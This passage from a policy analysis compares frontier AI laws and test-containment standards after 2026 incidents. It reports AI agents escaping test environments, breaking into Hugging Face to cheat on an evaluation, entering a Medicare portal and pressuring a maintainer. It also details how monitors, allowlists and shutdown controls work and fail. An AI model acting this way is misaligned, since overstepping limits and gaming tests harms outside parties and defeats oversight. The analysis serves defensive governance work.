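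The Act gives almost no detail on how to carry out the four duties, so a Code of Practice supplies it. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties are mandatory, and a provider that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign when the Code appeared in July 2025.

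The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory must first write a framework that states when lighter tests take place during development, how the company sorts risks into tiers, which safeguards go with each tier, and when it expects its models to pass the highest tier reached so far. The signatory must finalize the framework at least two weeks before the model's launch and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

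The signatory then lists what could go wrong, adds a fixed set of dangers, and writes scenarios for each. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a score, a matrix or a probability. The signatory compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk and may proceed only if the model meets them. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risk again. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report on the model. It reviews the framework at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident or a near miss.

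This goes further towards a common framework than anything in American law. A signatory cannot leave out a danger just because its own policy has no threshold for it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, models that escape human control, violations of fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The risk tiers must be measurable, at least one must be beyond what current models can do, and the company must leave a safety margin for abilities that its tests missed.

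But each company still decides where one tier ends and the next begins, and how much risk it finds acceptable. OpenAI could submit its Critical level and Google DeepMind its single threshold of added harm "at severe scale", and the Code would not require either company to adopt the other's. The AI Office might ask Google DeepMind how it measures severe scale, which would make that company's framework clearer but would not make the two frameworks comparable.

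The Commission has also hired a consortium to standardise cyber risk assessment. Developers test in very different ways, so if they have to use the consortium's methods, this could do more than the Code's text to make their results comparable.

On CSIS's reading, the AI Act itself accepts an internal evaluation of very capable models. The requirement to use outside experts comes from the Code, which waives it if the model is similar to one already considered safe or if the provider cannot find suitable experts. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, said in Lisbon in November that providers of such models must have external experts test them, and called this an obligation of the AI Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A company that has not signed the Code has more freedom in how it tests its models than her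 remark implies.

### Can Brussels act on an accident in a test?

The duties on providers have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only engage with companies informally. It gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can now demand information and access to a model, run its own evaluations, require safeguards, and restrict a model on the EU market or recall it. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* notes. The breaches at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and those by Claude, all happened after the duties took effect but before the enforcement powers did.

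Virkkunen considers the Act sufficient, and the Commission has publicly taken the same position. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier called the rules "fully fit for purpose", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in September to slow development so that safety research could catch up, another spokesperson replied that the EU already had everything in place to enforce safeguards.

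The EU AI Act is a product law, but the 2026 incidents mostly happened during tests or internal work. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules do not apply to the testing phase at all and leave Europeans unprotected. Benifei nevertheless told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs against dangerous models on the market but lacks political backing, money and technical staff.

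The Commission replies that the duties cover a model's whole life, from the start of its main training run until its retirement. According to Regnier, the Act applies from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The Act's text gives the Commission's position some support. Article 55, which contains the four duties, requires providers to assess and reduce risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", though that phrase describes planned field trials and is a poor fit for an agent that gets out of a simulation by accident.

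Another argument would avoid the exemption in some cases. The agents at Hugging Face ran partly on GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was already on the EU market, the Commission could argue that OpenAI had to assess the risks of a product it was selling, wherever the accident took place. This argument would not apply to a model that has only been used inside the laboratory. As developers use their strongest models internally for longer before release, more of the danger will arise where the law's application is most disputed. Lawyers were still contesting the Act's reach in October, when Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office was looking into both companies.

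The Commission may soon have to test its reading. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen acknowledged that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The companies replied on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, from early December, reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. On that theory, the Commission would only have to show that the company had not properly considered what the test might do, without claiming authority over the test itself.

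Even if the theory holds, the remedies are poorly suited to the problem. Withdrawing a model from the European market does little about a model that was never on it. Harshvardhan Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut one model down and is using another. He would prefer regulators to check whether companies keep the commitments they made in the Code, and to specify which safeguards regulators can demand, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed the problem. The AI Office might develop this approach case by case through enforcement.

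The AI Office has few people for the job, with a staff of around 125. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36. After US export controls on Anthropic's Mythos model, the EU needed months to get access to it for testing, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. By the autumn the AI Office had sent more than 30 requests for information, which Virkkunen rightly says is always the first step under the Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil-society groups are urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

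### California and New York

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, Senate Bill 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and would have placed duties on auditors and the operators of computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. The legislature left out the shutdown requirement, among other provisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An earlier draft of SB 53 would also have let the attorney general write rules, but under the final version the state's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

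SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. CSIS concluded from public estimates that only OpenAI and xAI met both conditions. But Anthropic, which knows its own training figures better than outsiders do, has published a framework to comply with the law. A law with a compute threshold depends on companies to determine whether it applies to them.

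The framework must explain how the developer identifies and reduces catastrophic risk, how it protects its model weights, whether it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few specified causes, such as a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and any outside involvement in them.

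California specifies the topics a framework must cover and the scale of harm it must address, but each developer sets its own thresholds, chooses its own tests and decides which safeguards are enough. Once a developer has published its framework, the attorney general can sue if the developer does not follow it, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Anthropic completed a round of tests three days late in 2024. Under SB 53, this could have been a violation if the deadline had been in the company's statutory framework. Anthropic would still have been allowed to double the interval between tests afterwards, provided that it published the change and its reasons. Because the law holds developers to their commitments but lets them commit to less, a cautious lawyer will advise a company to keep the binding document vague. This may be why Anthropic's compliance framework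 is separate from its more ambitious main policy.

Still, the separate document covers cyber offence, for which the main policy has no threshold. So a law that prescribes even a short list of dangers can make a developer address one it had put off. It is less clear that such a list would have helped with the 2026 incidents. None of them came near 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer could have assessed the risk of an agent getting into a few companies' servers, found it far below catastrophic, and still complied with the law. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes a serious cybersecurity breach.

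The first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but the final law dropped both provisions and is close to California's SB 53. Both laws apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in revenue, and both require a published framework. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An EU fine of 3 per cent of sales would come to $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion, so a developer subject to both New York and EU law has a reason to put EU compliance first.

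California and New York require developers only to say whether they used an outside evaluator, although Illinois has since made outside audits compulsory. The lack of checking is also the main concern of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of SB 53 by a group under Scott Singer that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 10 November. It supports leaving the choice of safeguards to companies for now. AI changes so fast that early rules might lock in bad policy, but waiting could expose the public to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies are meant to design their own practices and disclose their reasoning, and public bodies are meant to check the claims.

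The study finds that the law's results depend heavily on choices California makes in the first years. The state has to decide which companies the law covers, how detailed a framework must be, and how to sort the information it receives about incidents. It also needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller reports on serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI systems will automate AI research. Most of these tasks concern verification. The law relies largely on trusting developers, and California has yet to build much of what it needs to check their claims. The writers know the subject well, but some readers may think they are too close to it, because one now works at the state office that receives developers' reports, another at Anthropic, and an adviser to the study at OpenAI.

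### Australia plans a regulator, the UK has no bill

Australia announced its plans on the same day as the Carnegie study, seven weeks after disclosing the Medicare breach. The government intends to legislate AI Standards for all frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country, backed by a new regulator and "significant penalties". The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the six proposed duties. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, rapidly notify the government of incidents, publish a safety and security framework, and respond as standards and rules change.

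Australia's plan covers development as well as deployment, so it could avoid the dispute in Brussels about tests. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal, and a law limited to released products might not have covered it. Australia would also require independent evaluation, which California and New York leave to the developer. The duty to respond to updated standards may be the most important of the six, because it would let the authorities decide later what frameworks must contain. Its importance would depend on who writes those standards and whether the regulator can require developers to follow them.

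The announcement included no draft law, start date or definition of a frontier AI company. It also did not specify what counts as a serious risk or how an evaluator would get access to a company's confidential models.

The government published the recommendations of its Rapid Review of the Medicare breach at the same time, and accepted all 18. The review recommends considering mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of cyber incidents that agents cause and of misaligned behaviour by AI systems. It also recommends exploring legal protection for companies that report near misses, and considering changes to criminal law for serious misconduct. Accepting these recommendations commits the government to consider or explore the measures, but not to adopt them. A parliamentary committee had proposed the substance of all six duties in a letter to the prime minister on 12 October, which indicates some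 support beyond the cabinet.

In the United Kingdom, AISI tests frontier models with the companies' cooperation, so the government learns a good deal about what these models can do. However, no statute requires developers to have a framework, and the government has no AI law under which to act on the findings. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator, a week after a government update on AI that listed no frontier AI bill. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers the security of essential services, not the conduct of AI developers.

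### Congress and the states

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. The main proposal began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft released on 4 June by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Its rules for frontier developers resemble California's. They would apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue that have trained the most powerful models, and they use the same thresholds for harm, 50 people and $1 billion. Developers would still write their own frameworks, but Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes two major additions. Licensed independent auditors with full access to records, staff and systems would check every six months whether a company follows its framework, and penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. A month-long violation could therefore cost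 a company $30 million, compared with $1 million in California.

The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills, because a single bill would have had to pass through as many as eight committees. The part on frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the incident at Hugging Face (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). As of September, the House had not voted on any part of the package (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte then hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December.

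The delay has more to do with *pre-emption*, the displacement of state law by federal law, than with frameworks. The June draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI, and their general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights would remain. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Critics replied that this was hard to distinguish from abolishing them, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions, consumer advocates and a commission of House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

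This was the third attempt in Congress to ban state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban from a budget bill, and an effort to attach a ban to the annual defence bill also failed. In an executive order in December 2025, President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states with laws that his administration considers onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected.

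Supporters of pre-emption argue that fifty sets of state rules would burden companies and slow American AI. At a debate covered in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned of a "patchwork". Andy Jung of TechFreedom, another group that favours light regulation, added that each additional state law makes pre-emption harder for Congress. Opponents fear that a weak federal law would override stronger state protections.

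The patchwork argument is strong for AI law in general, because states have passed different rules on hiring, deepfakes, surveillance and many other subjects. It is weaker for frontier developers, because California and New York now use the same thresholds and require much the same document, and a bill in Massachusetts would do so too. The June draft would freeze state rules on AI development, which have so far converged. It would leave most rules on the use of AI in place, although those differ the most. Supporters of the draft can answer that the convergence may not last, since Democrats gained full control of six more states in November and Illinois already requires audits that California does not.

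Development is also the stage at which most of the 2026 incidents occurred. If a state wanted to require sealed environments for dangerous tests, the freeze would prevent it from doing so for three years, and the federal law would require only that developers describe their own approach and follow it. But the draft's audits and daily penalties are tougher than anything in California or New York. Those states would gain better enforcement now and give up the freedom to add requirements later. That trade would look more attractive if the federal law set a minimum standard for tests.

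Two other versions of pre-emption would avoid the trade. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's March draft would displace state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act to displace only less strict state laws, which would make the federal rules a minimum. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may proceed without him.

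She will have more allies from January, after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Her bill lapses when the current Congress ends, so she would have to reintroduce it. The new majorities, at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, are too small to override a veto. The White House has recommended legislation to displace state laws that it considers cumbersome, so a federal floor that left stricter state laws in place would give the president little of what he has asked for.

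These jurisdictions differ most in what an authority can do when a developer follows its framework but the framework is too weak. In the EU, the authority can intervene after the fact. California and New York have no procedure for approving a framework, so a weak one is lawful as long as it covers the required subjects.

| Jurisdiction | Scope | Does the developer write its own framework? | Can a regulator reject it? | Maximum penalty |
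|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** (in force) | Models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the AI Office | Yes; the Code prescribes a structure and a list of dangers | No approval in advance, but the AI Office can demand safeguards or restrict a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **California** (in force) | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Yes, under required headings | No; the attorney general can sue over missing content or a broken promise | $1 million per violation |
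| **New York** (from January 2027) | As in California | Yes, under required headings | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **Australia** (planned) | "Frontier AI" companies; no definition yet | Yes | Undecided | "Significant"; no figure yet |
| **US federal** (draft of June 2026) | Most powerful models and more than $500 million in revenue | Yes | Licensed auditors check whether the developer follows it | $1 million per violation per day |
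| **UK** | No frontier AI statute | No legal duty to have one | No | None |

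## Containment standards for training and testing

Most developers made their main safeguards a condition of release, as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does for every model below its Critical level. This made sense while the main danger came from criminal users, who cannot misuse a model that only the developer's staff can reach. But in 2026 agents entered outside systems before release, with no criminal directing them. AISI saw its own incident as a sign of "a shift in the risk landscape", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

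### Why duties would have to begin earlier

Long before the incidents, some researchers had called for developers' duties to begin before a model's release. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer on how companies govern their internal use of AI, recommended extending safety frameworks to models that only a developer's own staff use. It also recommended that companies test these models for *scheming*, the covert pursuit of aims their makers did not intend, before putting them to work. Companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before release, as Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, and Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

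Lawyers and legislators joined the debate after the incidents. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), an analysis for the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, called for safeguards that cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists insufficient control over internal deployment, training and containment as one of ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety.

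The period "before release" includes both internal use and testing, which need different rules. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was doing practical work for OpenAI, so a duty to check models before internal use might have caught it. The agents in the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI incidents were taking tests. A duty to test models earlier would not have prevented those incidents, because the testing was itself the dangerous activity. It might even have caused more of them, since testers measuring cyber ability often remove a model's safeguards and tell it to attack something. Duties that apply before release therefore have to include rules for the tests themselves.

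One objection to containment rules is that developers run enormous numbers of experiments, nearly all of them harmless, and a rule for each would slow research for little benefit. How strong this objection is depends on which experiments the rules cover. The ten voluntary practices that three US agencies published in October are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) particularly had in mind unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards". That description fits the tests that went wrong in 2026 and excludes most routine research.

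### The ten American practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) groups its practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It builds on two documents that security teams already use. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 lists what an organisation should achieve to manage cyber risk, under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. NIST's SP 800-61r3 applies that framework to security incidents. The practices refer to individual entries in the framework, so a company can see which of its existing measures it would have to extend.

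The framework's first three headings correspond roughly to the "prepare" stage, and the next three keep their names as stages. Reporting, which the framework treats as part of response and recovery, became a separate stage. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the agencies also drew on a report about protecting identity tokens, the digital passes used to verify software's identity, and on the experience of NIST's AI centre, CAISSI, in running secure tests. A task group of NIST's AI consortium commented on the text.

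The first practice, preparation, concerns technical controls. A developer should give an agent access only to the information, systems and tools that its task requires, a principle that security engineers call least privilege. Where possible, the developer should use each piece of infrastructure for only one run. The agent should be able to reach only the network addresses on a strict list, through a gateway that the developer monitors. The developer should restrict anything that would let an agent's activity persist or return after a shutdown, especially copies of the model's weights and places where the model could run unobserved. The developer also needs a way to stop an agent quickly.

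Security teams have applied most of these measures to people and ordinary software for years. The agencies' new expectation is that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", as quoted in the National Law Review. A developer that takes this seriously cannot treat a security gap as harmless because the agent has no reason to try it. In Anthropic's case, a strict list of permitted addresses would have blocked the connection unless somebody deliberately allowed it, whatever Anthropic and its testing partner each believed about the other's arrangements.

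Under the second practice, a developer should score incidents by severity, hold drills, give outsiders a way to report problems, and have independent auditors assess its controls. It should also assess the risks before a training run or test begins, and start only if senior leadership is satisfied. One assessment may cover many runs, which is practical because Anthropic's review alone covered more than 141,000. However, a mistake in the assessment then affects every run that relies on it.

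Under the third practice, **Detect**, developers should define what each agent may do and where it may go. AISI assumed its agents would leave outsiders alone, so it had not told them to. Writing down the boundary might have exposed that assumption. The developer should then monitor the model, the software that gives it tools, the computer it runs on and the network. It can also plant *canaries*, decoys outside the agent's boundary that raise an alarm if an agent touches them.

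Monitoring the model itself, including its written reasoning, goes beyond normal security practice. At a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May, which had more than 400 participants, attendees warned that conventional tools may miss unauthorised actions by an agent or changes in a model's behaviour, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Under the fourth practice, developers should also keep agents away from monitoring systems and logs, have people and AI systems attack the monitors to find weaknesses, and assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor reading it.

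OpenAI staff had noticed the agents' activity in May, but the managers who handled the July outage did not understand its meaning, so better detection would not have been enough. The drills and severity scores in the second practice are more relevant to that failure than any additional monitor, though the scores are useful only if they determine who has to be told.

**Respond.** The fifth practice asks developers to preserve the model's weights, its saved intermediate versions, the test environment and the logs, including records of actions that the controls blocked. Investigators of an ordinary break-in can often rerun the attack on a copy of the system, but an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, so they may never manage to reproduce what happened. The logs should be hard to tamper with and complete enough to reconstruct the agent's reasoning and actions. People should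 verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, presumably because a closely related model could share the faults of the one under investigation.

Investigators should also look for similar failures among other agents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach this way, though it took weeks. Keeping so much evidence can conflict with rules on privacy and data retention. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, writing in the National Law Review, advise companies to resolve such conflicts before an incident.

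The sixth practice is to stop the activity. Systems should automatically shut down affected runs and pause similar agents. Staff should revoke any credentials the agents obtained, rebuild compromised environments, and close hidden communication channels. Shutdown rules should also apply when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it. Security teams often begin by isolating one machine, but participants in the NIST workshop pointed out that this may not contain an agent with access to many tools and connected services. Isolating one machine would have been even less effective against hundreds of agents working together.

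**Recover.** Before restarting agents, a developer should rebuild its systems from verified versions and check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. It should also test whether the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did, and record who accepted the remaining risk. This seventh practice fits the Hugging Face case better than any other practice does, because OpenAI repaired the July outage and resumed its tests without recognising the cause. If OpenAI had been required to show that the repair would have prevented the outage, someone would have had to find the cause. But staff would first have had to treat the outage as a possible control incident instead of a technical fault.

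Unlike ordinary software, a model in training may learn from an incident, which complicates recovery. If an agent broke a rule and scored well, further training could strengthen the behaviour that led to the breach. If the developer penalised only the breaches that its monitors caught, the model could learn to conceal breaches. The agencies ask for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces such behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

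The last three practices cover reporting to affected parties, governments and the public. A developer should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those whose systems it used only to reach another target, as happened to Modal's customer in the Hugging Face breach. It should share timelines and transcripts with those parties' security staff. Once it has met its legal duties, it should voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA about control incidents and near misses, and explain why the agent acted as it did. Where appropriate, it should inform the public as early as feasible.

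### Gaps in the practices

CyberScoop called the October practices the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the closed environments in which developers test models. That description is more accurate than the one from lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, who call the practices the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about the risks of AI agents. Five countries had already published joint guidance on securing agents in critical infrastructure and defence on 1 May, as Edwards (2026) reported in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*.

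A co-founder of the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the agencies for addressing their guidance to developers, although none of the organisations that agents broke into was training or testing an agent at the time. This is true of the victims, but the eighth practice covers what developers owe them after a breach, and guidance for developers is a reasonable starting point for preventing breaches.

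His second criticism is more serious. The practices list four layers to monitor but leave out identity, meaning the accounts and permissions an agent uses to act. The organisation whose systems the agent accesses often holds the records of those permissions, so the agent has less chance to alter them. He would check an agent's description of its own actions against these records. The agencies tell developers to revoke stolen credentials, but that helps only after somebody notices the theft. Mitiga has a commercial interest in wider security monitoring, but the criticism can still be valid.

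The practices also fall short of a technical standard. Phrases such as "where possible" leave room for judgement, and one company's leadership may accept a risk that another's would refuse. Two developers could both claim to follow all ten practices yet run the same test under very different conditions.

According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST also plans to revise SP 800-61 and is considering two parts, one on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and one on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. It may update its logging guidance so that investigators can find out what a model did and which version did it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice of 2 November, also mentions possible new resources to help model developers prepare.

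### Britain's preference for best practice

Four days before the US agencies published their practices, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), its view of the practices and controls that developers most urgently need. AISI argued that AI had progressed faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, especially as risks now emerge during development. It based its view on three years of testing and research, and on work with industry and other technical bodies such as CAISSI. On 22 September, before the paper came out, the prime minister had promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency.

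AISI wants to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort rather than mandate requirements, and it hopes the resulting best practice can later inform formal technical standards. A good reason to develop best practice first is that developers are still learning how to contain agents that look for weaknesses, and a detailed standard written in 2026 could lock in methods that fail against the models of 2027. But developers can decline to take part, and those most likely to decline may be the ones with the worst practices.

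AISI cannot impose requirements because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes, it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see models before release or hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee thinks that government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept.

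Ministers have taken a small step in that direction. On the day AISI published its statement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. He also said AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would work with the ministry responsible for digital policy on ways to contain incidents involving agents.

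### What AISI and OpenAI say they changed

The AI Security Institute (AISI) and OpenAI have each given their own account of how they tightened their tests. AISI paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations after its July incident and promised to make three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute had made all three changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluations. It describes this work as a first phase, with more to come.

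OpenAI's changes went further because it had more to rebuild. Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped all work in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work individually. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced standing permissions, and separated riskier work from the internet, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). An agent that compromises one task or service should no longer automatically gain wider access to the network.

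By November, OpenAI had concluded that frontier models should be trained without live internet access. It cited the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, which suggests that it could relax the rule if these improved. It now runs models inside restricted software environments on virtual machines and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. During training, when a model's alignment is least certain, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, alignment and other controls become more important.

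OpenAI no longer trusts containment alone, so it also monitors frontier models in most settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. It evaluates how easily monitors can recognise misconduct in a model's reasoning and actions. Cheating is easier to detect when the model writes down its plan. OpenAI has also introduced *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its next use.

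OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. The test's realism also makes it risky, because an agent that succeeds may have escaped containment. The US agencies accept AI systems as attackers only where actions beyond their task could not harm critical systems. OpenAI's method would meet that condition only if a second barrier contained any agent that got through the one being tested.

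| Subject | US agencies' practices | AISI's own tests | OpenAI's research | Could an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Internet access** | Only listed addresses, through a monitored gateway | Allowed in the July test; tighter controls since | No live access during frontier training | Yes, if allowed to test the connection |
| **Monitoring** | Model, surrounding software, computer and network | While tests run | All internal deployments that use tools, and most others | Only with access to the monitors and logs |
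| **Restarting after an incident** | Leadership accepts the risk after staff verify containment | Three changes before the riskiest tests | Case-by-case review of paused work | The decision, yes; whether it was sound, only with the evidence |
| **Outside scrutiny** | Independent auditors and evaluators | Support from the National Cyber Security Centre | Internal advisory group and a committee of the foundation's board | Yes, if the auditor publishes its findings |
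| **Force** | Voluntary | Self-imposed | Company policy | Yes, from the published text |

The three agree that someone must control an agent's connections, monitor it and deliberately decide when to restart it. They differ most on internet access, partly because they describe different activities. OpenAI can train a model offline, whereas AISI wants to know what a model could do for an attacker with internet access. The agencies' gateway could serve both purposes, but it lets the operator choose which addresses to permit.

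Outsiders can verify very little of this from published documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) argues that transparency alone cannot solve the problem, because many relevant details are confidential, often for good reason, and take expertise to interpret. It proposes independent auditors who see the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on. Containment is a good subject for such audits because some of its requirements can be checked directly. An auditor can try a connection or trigger a shutdown without settling how dangerous the model is. But a connection that is closed on the day of the audit may be open a week later, so a single visit would prove little about thousands of later tests.

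### What safer tests may fail to show

OpenAI reports that containment has been very expensive and has delayed its frontier research. Monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing it needs during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A competitor that skipped the monitoring could do about a fifth more work on the same machines. AISI's pause also meant that for about two months the British government learned less than it otherwise might have about the most dangerous cyber abilities of new models.

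Sealing the test environment also makes the results less informative, a drawback that is harder to measure. AISI gave its agents internet access because real attackers have it. An attacker can look up a recently discovered flaw, download a tool or ask someone for help. An agent in a sealed environment can't do any of this, and it may also notice that its surroundings are artificial and behave differently. A model's success in a sealed test is therefore more informative than its failure. A model that breaks into a well-defended simulated network without the internet is probably at least as dangerous with it, but one that fails might have succeeded with a search engine. Developers that rely on sealed tests should lower their thresholds to allow for this.

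An open connection can also make a test less accurate. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat, and an agent that finds the answers online can get a high score without having the ability being tested. Uncontrolled access can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, just as a sealed environment can make it look safer. With controlled access, testers at least have a record of what the agent looked up, so they can tell whether it solved a problem or copied the answer.

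Testers can recover some of the realism by putting copies of websites, software and whole company networks inside the sealed environment. But copies are expensive and go out of date quickly, and they cannot easily reproduce people, such as the open-source maintainer whom an agent pressured in AISI's test. A ban on internet access would rule out some tests that a government has good reason to run. A standard could instead make sealed tests the default and allow internet access only if the tester can explain what a sealed test would miss, limits the agent to the addresses it needs, and has someone watching who can stop it.

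## How far existing cybersecurity law reaches

Hospitals, banks and power companies have had legal duties to secure their computers for years. If the same duties covered frontier AI developers, legislators would have less need to write new ones. But most cybersecurity law requires an organisation to keep intruders out of its own systems, and the 2026 incidents began inside the developers' systems and spread to other people's.

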